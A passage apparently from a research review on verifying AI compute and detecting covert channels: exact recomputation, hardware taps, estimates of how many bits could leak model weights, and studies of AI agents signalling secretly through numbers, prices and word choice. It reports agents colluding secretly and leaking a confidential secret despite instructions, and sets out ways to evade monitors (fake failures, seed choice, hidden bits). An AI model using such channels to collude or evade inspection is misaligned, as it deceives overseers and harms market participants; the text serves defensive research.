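Emulation is slow, so he proposes checking random samples. If an operator misreports 0.1% of its records, 3,200 samples have a 96% chance of including at least one false record. Checking 3,200 sequences of 6,000 tokens a day, for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, takes about three high-end CPUs, or 30 if emulation makes the work ten times slower.

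Cankaya's most demanding case is 32,000 sequences of 100,000 tokens a day. He calculates that this would take 275 CPUs, which assumes that they run at full speed. At 60% of full speed, which he assumes for the smaller case, it would take about 460, or 4,600 with the tenfold slowdown, well above the "tens to hundreds" in his summary. His formula also leaves out part of the attention computation, which grows with the length of the text. Even so, 4,600 CPUs are a modest expense next to a data centre with 200,000 GPUs.

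The operator can record a cryptographic hash of the last layer's output instead of storing or sending all the internal values of the computation. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if one bit of the input changes. The verifier recomputes the output and checks that its hash matches. This wouldn't work with approximate replay, because even the smallest rounding difference would produce a different hash.

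### Calculating with integers

Integer addition gives the same sum in any order, so a model that uses only integers avoids rounding noise that depends on the order of addition. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (Karim, 2026) presents a program that converts a model's weights to integers once and then runs the model without floating-point numbers. The program replaces exponentials with integer tables and computes square roots with an integer method.

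Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, produced logits with the same hash on an Apple laptop and an AMD server, whose processors use different instruction sets. Karim also split the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE-1B-7B across six machines in three locations, including two Raspberry Pis, and got the same hash as on a single machine.

The largest model tested was GLM-4.5-Air, with 107 billion weights. In integer form it takes up 427 GB, about twice its size in BF16. Three machines, none with enough memory for the whole model, ran it together to answer a question about the capital of France. The seven-token answer took 633.6 seconds, including setup and processing the prompt. The results at all 46 layers matched a single machine's bit for bit.

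The integer model only approximates the original. In a test of the small Qwen model, the two versions had the same most likely token at 509 of 512 positions, and the other three were near-ties. For GLM-4.5-Air, Karim compared only the first 16 layers with the floating-point version. Their outputs stayed close, but the two versions sent tokens to different experts in 32 of 480 cases.

The program is no faster than ordinary software, and on GPUs Karim has shown matching results only for a single matrix multiplication. Its results still depend on which tokens it processes together, because it scales each group of values by the largest one before rounding. A verifier would therefore have to know the grouping, as with floating-point numbers. According to Karim, another project, detllm, has solved this problem for a model with 0.6 billion weights. Karim's company, Pelloran, sells services built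 on the program.

A less radical approach keeps 8-bit integers for the large multiplications and restricts the scaling factors between them to powers of two. Multiplying by a power of two changes only a floating-point number's exponent, so it causes no rounding unless the result is too large or too small for the format. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) uses this property to ensure that different GPU kernels produce bit-for-bit identical results.

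### Rival states and network taps

Exactly reproducible results let parties who don't trust each other settle a dispute by comparing outputs. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a commercial service in which independent parties re-run a model's computations and any difference counts as evidence of dishonesty.

Rival states that agree to limit AI development would have a harder problem, because an inspector must be able to tell whether a data centre is running forbidden work, while its owner wants to keep models and customer data secret. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* measures how much of the outgoing data a permitted computation can account for. If that computation assigns probability p to the token actually sent, the token leaves −log₂ p bits unexplained, so a token that exact recomputation reproduces with certainty leaves none.

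The proposal includes three ways to check an output without exposing secrets. The owner can recompute it in a facility the inspector controls, the inspector can recompute it in one the owner controls, or the owner can supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a result is correct without revealing the data behind it. The paper sketches a plan for a prototype but reports no measurements.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that sits on every cable between the data centre and the outside world and sends the inspector hashes of all data passing in either direction. The inspector can later pick a hash and demand that the owner produce the matching data and show which computation created them. Optical splitters give each side a copy of the other's signals, so neither has to trust the other's processors.

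The device also removes hidden channels in packet timing and headers. It buffers packets and releases them on a fixed schedule, and it overwrites header fields that a sender could otherwise choose. Some of these fields must be unpredictable for security, so the two sides generate them together. Each side commits to a random number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. The result is random as long as at least one side is honest.

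The remaining channel is mostly the choice of tokens. Cankaya and colleagues estimate from tests by Rinberg and colleagues that statistical replay still leaves about 0.1 bits per token for hidden data. A data centre with 200,000 GPUs, each generating 2,000 tokens per second, could then leak 40 million bits per second, enough to extract a 1 TB model in 2.3 days. This worst case assumes that every GPU is generating text and the owner can manipulate all of it.

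Cankaya and colleagues recommend exact recomputation because it would close this channel. As an alternative, they suggest that each server send its 50 or so highest logits to the device, which would add enough noise to mask the rounding differences and then pick the token itself. They estimate that this would add microseconds to the roughly 30 milliseconds it takes to generate each token, but they have not built or tested the device or the noise filter.

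*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* outlines a similar system in which confidential data never leave the monitored facility, even in encrypted form.

### What an exact match leaves open

An exact match confirms that a declared computation produces the declared output, but an operator who can choose the seed can still hide a message in that choice, as with statistical replay. The joint random numbers that Cankaya and colleagues use for packet headers could also serve as seeds.

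The same problem arises with the recorded conditions. An operator may truthfully report a batch size but have chosen it because it tips a near-tie towards a particular token, and the replay will still match. Batch-invariant kernels prevent this because the batch size no longer affects the output. But this also means an inspector cannot use the output to detect undeclared requests running alongside the declared ones. Cankaya suggests that an agreement could require batch-dependent kernels to keep this check possible.

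Even those kernels do not always reveal a false report. In some of Cankaya's tests, batches of four and five gave identical results. Batch size made no difference when a model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens.

An operator can also exaggerate how much work a computation took, to hide that some chips were used for other work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists several ways to do this, such as claiming to have run the same job more times than it was run, or submitting a program with steps that don't affect the result and then skipping them. The paper describes the second as the hardest to counter. In both cases the outputs still match when the inspector recomputes them, so the inspector needs separate evidence, such as measurements of the chips' activity.

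Exact recomputation also fails to detect messages hidden in a model's inputs. The model can repeat such a message in its answer, and an exact replay will reproduce it. The inspector therefore has to check that every input came through the monitored cable or from an approved source. Cankaya and colleagues place no limit on hidden messages that travel into the data centre, because customers' prompts are free text. Rewriting the prompts might remove such messages but could also make the service worse.

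Timing and failures can also still carry data. Large data centres regularly lose connections and hardware, so an owner can fake a failure and choose the token at which an answer breaks off. For answers of up to 8,000 tokens, each choice carries up to 13 bits. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 genuine failures a day in a centre with 200,000 GPUs, so an owner who hides fake failures among them could send about 1,250 bits a day. At that rate, leaking a 1 TB model would take over 17 million years, and leaking a 256-bit key would take five hours.

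Some forbidden work needs only a little secret communication. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that much of reinforcement learning consists of generating answers, which looks like ordinary use of a model. A developer could generate the answers on the 95% of its chips that are under inspection and calculate the training updates on the other 5% in a secret data centre. It would still have to bring each updated model back into the inspected centre, and bandwidth limits could slow that transfer.

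Nor does recomputation catch a model that has itself learned to hide data in its answers, like those in the TrojanStego experiments.

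## Numbers as signals between AI agents, 2026

Replay and exact recomputation can't detect a signal that the model itself chooses, because a correct run also produces it. Suppose two companies' AI agents bid against each other, and one bids $313,378 to point its rival to market 378, as USWest did in the FCC auction. A verifier with the same weights, prompt and seed also gets $313,378, so the bid passes. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge this gap in a footnote that excludes models that reveal their own weights as intended behaviour.

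The bid gives the verifier no new information, because the verifier already has the agent's private instructions, but it can give some to the rival agent, which doesn't have them.

A colluding agent may not need to learn much from the others. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) describes a procurement platform where agents from competing suppliers secretly decide who should win each round. Naming the winner takes one to three bits.

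### When secret collusion pays

In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents*, Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues (2024) work out when agents gain from colluding in secret. They split an agent's objective into a main goal, such as profit, and conditions on how to reach it, such as not breaking the law. If collusion raises profit and the agent loses points only when someone catches it, secret collusion scores highest. For example, if collusion adds 10 points and getting caught subtracts 50, honest agents score 0, open colluders −40 and secret colluders 10. Training towards a badly specified objective can lead agents to collude secretly even if they have no wish to deceive anyone.

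The agents also have to agree on a code without openly discussing it. Motwani and colleagues tested whether two copies of GPT-4 could do this by making the same choice. The copies picked the same random integer about 50% of the time and the same simple code 56% of the time, but the same complex code only 16% of the time.

AI agents can sometimes coordinate without exchanging messages. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa et al., 2026) tested more than 20 models on games that players win by independently choosing the same option. The models often did as well as people or better, and models from the same family agreed more often. The models did poorly when the obvious choice depended on numerical common sense or subtle cultural knowledge. More reasoning did not help, and GPT-OSS 120B often ended up choosing whichever option came first in a shuffled list. Limiting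 messages cannot prevent this kind of coordination, but shuffling the list separately for each agent should stop them from using list order to coordinate.

Most studies of covert signalling choose the partners in advance. *Who Else Is In?* (2026) examines how an agent finds willing partners in the first place, which it can do with hints vague enough to deny later. Agents may not use codes when they believe their channel is private. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) analyses 1,869 messages that pairs of agents exchanged over such a channel in a bluffing game. Almost 80% revealed the sender's hand, and 74% contained an explicit pact not to challenge the partner.

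### Ten numbers per message

*When Numbers Start Talking* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do when they can send each other only numbers. Two copies of the same model played a game in which each chose to cooperate or defect. Each agent's prompt described it as either cooperative or selfish, but did not include its partner's disposition. The first agent sent a message, the second read it and replied, and then both chose.

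| Game | Both cooperate | One cooperates, the other defects | Both defect | GPT-4o's most common number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma (penalties) | 1 each | 5 for the cooperator, 0 for the defector | 3 each | 1 (42%) |
| Snowdrift | 3 each | 1 for the cooperator, 5 for the defector | 0 each | 3 (31%) |
| Stag Hunt | 4 each | 0 for the cooperator, 3 for the defector | 2 each | 4 (33%) |
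| Harmony | 5 each | 2 for the cooperator, 3 for the defector | 1 each | 5 (65%) |

In the main condition, Buscemi and colleagues prompted agents to send a message of exactly ten numbers with up to three digits each, without giving the numbers any meaning. In a second condition, they asked only for a random sequence of ten numbers and did not mention communication. In a third, the software inserted random numbers that neither agent had written. They ran each condition with decimal and hexadecimal numbers, and added games with ordinary English messages and games with no messages.

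The study tested GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, all well behind the strongest models of late 2026. It ran 50 single-round games and 20 ten-round games for each combination of model, game, pair of personalities and kind of message, for a total of 26,880 games.

Ten whole numbers from 0 to 999 can carry 10 × log₂ 1,000, or about 100 bits. The agents used only a small part of this capacity. The table shows the five most common numbers' share of all numbers sent in the main condition, with ranges across the four games.

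| Model | Decimal, one round | Decimal, ten rounds | Hexadecimal, one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93–97% | 90–100% | 6–18% |
| Mistral Large | 65–89% | 95–100% | 33–56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98–100% | 100% | 52–79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 91–100% | 98–100% | 43–50% |

Most of the common decimal numbers were payoffs. GPT-4o's most common number in each game was the payoff for mutual cooperation, and so was Claude Haiku 4.5's. In the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4o used 39 different numbers, with an entropy of about 2.1 bits per number. The numbers in a message were far from independent, so ten of them carried less than the 21 bits that ten independent numbers would. In 18 of 50 Snowdrift games between a cooperative and a selfish agent, the cooperative agent sent ten 3s and the selfish agent sent ten 5s. A message that repeats one of five possible numbers ten times carries at most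 2.3 bits.

Even these patterns did not form a readable code. In Stag Hunt, GPT-4o's cooperative agent sent ten 4s and received ten 3s in 18 games, then cooperated in nine of them and defected in the other nine. In one Prisoner's Dilemma game, the cooperative agent sent the Fibonacci numbers from 1 to 55. The selfish agent clearly recognised the pattern, because it continued the series to 144, but it then defected.

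### Do agents react to the numbers?

Buscemi and colleagues then tested whether an agent's decision depended on the numbers it received. For each combination of model, game and pair of personalities, they measured how much the most frequent number in a message revealed about the recipient's choice. They compared this with the same measure after shuffling the messages. At a 5% significance level, about one combination in 20 should pass by chance.

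| Who produced the numbers | Single-round games | Ten-round games |
|---|---|---|
| The software, at random | 0 of 53 combinations | 3 of 61 |
| An agent told to send a message | 21 of 60 | 29 of 69 |
| An agent asked only for random numbers | 23 of 57 | 12 of 63 |

The 23 of 57 in the last row matters because nobody had told those agents to communicate. If their partners did react to the numbers, a ban on numerical messages would not be enough, since numbers that an agent writes for another purpose can also influence its partner. Models asked for random numbers also fail to produce truly random ones. In the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the entropy of GPT-4o's attempts was slightly lower, relative to its maximum, than that of the inserted noise. (In subliminal learning, too, number sequences carry traits that nobody meant to send, though there the recipient trains on them.)

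But the test may overstate how much the agents reacted, because it combines the decisions of both agents in a pair. In the typical Snowdrift exchange, the cooperative agent received 5s and cooperated, while the selfish one received 3s and defected. The numbers would match the decisions even if neither agent had read them. Inserted noise doesn't depend on the sender, so it cannot create this pattern. The published description does not indicate that the shuffling kept the two roles apart. If the roles were mixed, some of the 21 and 23 positive results may only reflect who sent the numbers. Separate results for pairs with matching personalities would show how many of them do.

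The effects on cooperation varied in direction. In Stag Hunt, instructing agents to send decimal messages lowered cooperation in GPT-4o's mixed pairs to 35%, from 52% with no messages. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, selfish pairs of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 53% of the time with decimal messages and 2% with English ones. Inserting random numbers reduced cooperation between cooperative Mistral agents in the same game to 59%, compared with 95% in the other conditions, although the agents' choices did not depend on which numbers they received.

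Buscemi and colleagues describe their results as evidence about preconditions for covert coordination. The experiment doesn't show secret collusion, because the prompt told the agents to signal, they had no monitor to hide from, and cooperation in these games harmed no outsider.

Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Despite Instructions*. They found that some pairs of frontier models learned over repeated rounds to pass on a secret through the sender's choice among four accurate summaries, even though the sender had been told to keep it confidential.

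Buscemi and colleagues recommend that monitors compare the entropy of agents' messages with that of truly random numbers, because the gap appeared in every model they tested, while the effects on behaviour varied. Such a test would have trouble telling ordinary numbers from coded ones, because an honest agent that repeats the same price also produces low-entropy messages, and a well-encrypted message looks random.

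### Fixing the format

An operator can instead limit which numbers an agent may send. Suppose a supplier's agent sends an offer with a price, a quantity and a delivery date. It could justify any whole-dollar price from $300,000 to $310,000. It can also put the three fields in any order and write the price as 305000, 305,000 or 3.05e5. The table adds one rule at a time.

| Rule added | Choices left | Hidden bits per offer |
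|---|---|---|
| None | 180,018 | 17.5 |
| Fixed order of fields | 30,003 | 14.9 |
| One permitted way to write a price | 10,001 | 13.3 |
| Prices in steps of $1,000 | 11 | 3.5 |
| A public rule picks among the justified prices | 1 | 0 |

Honest agents lose nothing under the first two rules. Rounding to the nearest $1,000 changes the price by at most $500, or about 0.17%, and removes almost ten bits. That would slow a thief smuggling out model weights in such offers by a factor of nearly four. But the remaining 3.5 bits are more than the one to three that Ghanem's colluding suppliers need.

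Tailor (2026), in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, states that an agent free to choose among M equally valid options can still send log₂ M bits, whatever the format. This applies to every message, so ten offers with 11 possible prices each can carry about 35 bits in total. Motwani and colleagues prove that, after an ideal paraphrase, a message can hide at most as many bits as the entropy of its possible meanings.

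Only a rule that makes the choice for the agent removes the last bits. The rule could always pick the lowest justified price or use a public random number. If the agent could redraw the number until it liked the result, it would regain the choice, so Tailor ties the number to a public source and to the messages already sent.

The rule also requires the operator to know which options are valid. The operator can know this for a rudeness score that a trusted program can recompute, but a supplier's lowest acceptable price depends on costs that only the supplier knows. An agent could send a signal by misstating those costs to shift the range of justified prices. Motwani and colleagues describe a similar case, in which the order of an agent's tasks depends on events the monitor can't observe. A rule that sets the price also prevents honest agents from bargaining.

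### What the proofs cost

Tailor's system puts a small checking program between the agents. The program rewrites each message in a standard form, with a fixed field order and numeric precision. It checks that every value is on a permitted list, that the message follows the previous one, and that it uses the right public random number. A cryptographic proof or similar certificate must then show that the sender applied the agreed rules. If any check fails, the other agent never receives the message.

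With a full proof for every message, the median turn took 27.5 seconds, so a negotiation of 20 messages would take about nine minutes. A faster version proved only about one turn in six, and its turns without a proof took a median of 0.33 milliseconds. If each proof still takes 27.5 seconds, the faster version averages about 4.6 seconds per turn. That delay could be acceptable for purchasing decisions that take days, but not for agents that exchange hundreds of messages to finish a task.

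Tailor's proof that the whole system limits leakage depends on how much information can escape through timing, tool use and other routes that the checks leave open. The operator must estimate these amounts, and the limit fails if any estimate is too low.

The experiments don't show whether the cryptographic proofs are worth using. Tailor measured how much better than guessing a decoder could recover a hidden state from the messages. The advantage was 0.315 for unrestricted messages, 0.241 after paraphrasing and 0.000 with a fixed format alone. The full system also scored 0.000 in its strictest tests, so this measure couldn't show any improvement over the fixed format. The model tests used small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and stronger models may find signals that these missed.

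In these tests, agents using the fixed format completed 83% of tasks exactly, compared with 63% for agents with unrestricted messages. The decoder's advantage was 0.35 in negotiation and planning but 0.02 in summarisation. Tailor attributes such differences to the number of valid options, as the limit predicts. In a separate test with an attacker that adapted its code, the worst-case leak was 2.585 bits (log₂ 6), the capacity of a free choice among six options.

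### Agents from different organisations

When agents belong to different companies, no one can inspect all the models involved. A marketplace operator sees only messages, tool calls and timing, and sometimes only part of those. Ghanem uses a standard result from statistics to calculate how much such an observer could detect. If ε is the divergence between honest and colluding behaviour, measured with natural logarithms, then

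detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + √(ε/2).

For ε = 0.005, √(ε/2) is 0.05, so a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of honest groups can catch at most 6% of colluding ones, whatever test it uses. If the monitor has access to only half of the colluders' messages, and each message contributes equally to the divergence, the maximum falls to about 4.5%.

More observations help the monitor. If each round adds 0.005 to the divergence and the rounds are independent, the divergence reaches 0.5 after 100 rounds, and the maximum rises to 51%. To combine rounds from different sessions, the operator must recognise the same agents from one session to the next. If the agents use perfectly secure steganography, the divergence stays at zero however many rounds the monitor observes.

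Ghanem also proposes a detector that combines several statistical tests, but the result tables contain placeholder numbers, so they provide no evidence that the detector works. The analysis does support strict formats, since tools that accept only structured arguments leave agents fewer places to hide a signal.

Operators can also look for collusion in its effects, without finding or decoding a message. *Colosseum* (2026) gives agents a shared task with a known objective and measures regret, the gap between what they achieved and the best they could have achieved together. In its experiments, collusion fell significantly when an overseer either audited the agents' secret channel or checked their claims.

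Regret alone can't distinguish collusion from incompetence, so *Colosseum* also uses a language model to analyse what the agents wrote. Ghanem adds that regret may miss collusion that barely changes the outcome. In a real market, the operator also doesn't know what each supplier's honest price would have been.

Little research on such defences has been published so far. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found collusion between agents "severely under-studied", both in experiments and in theory.
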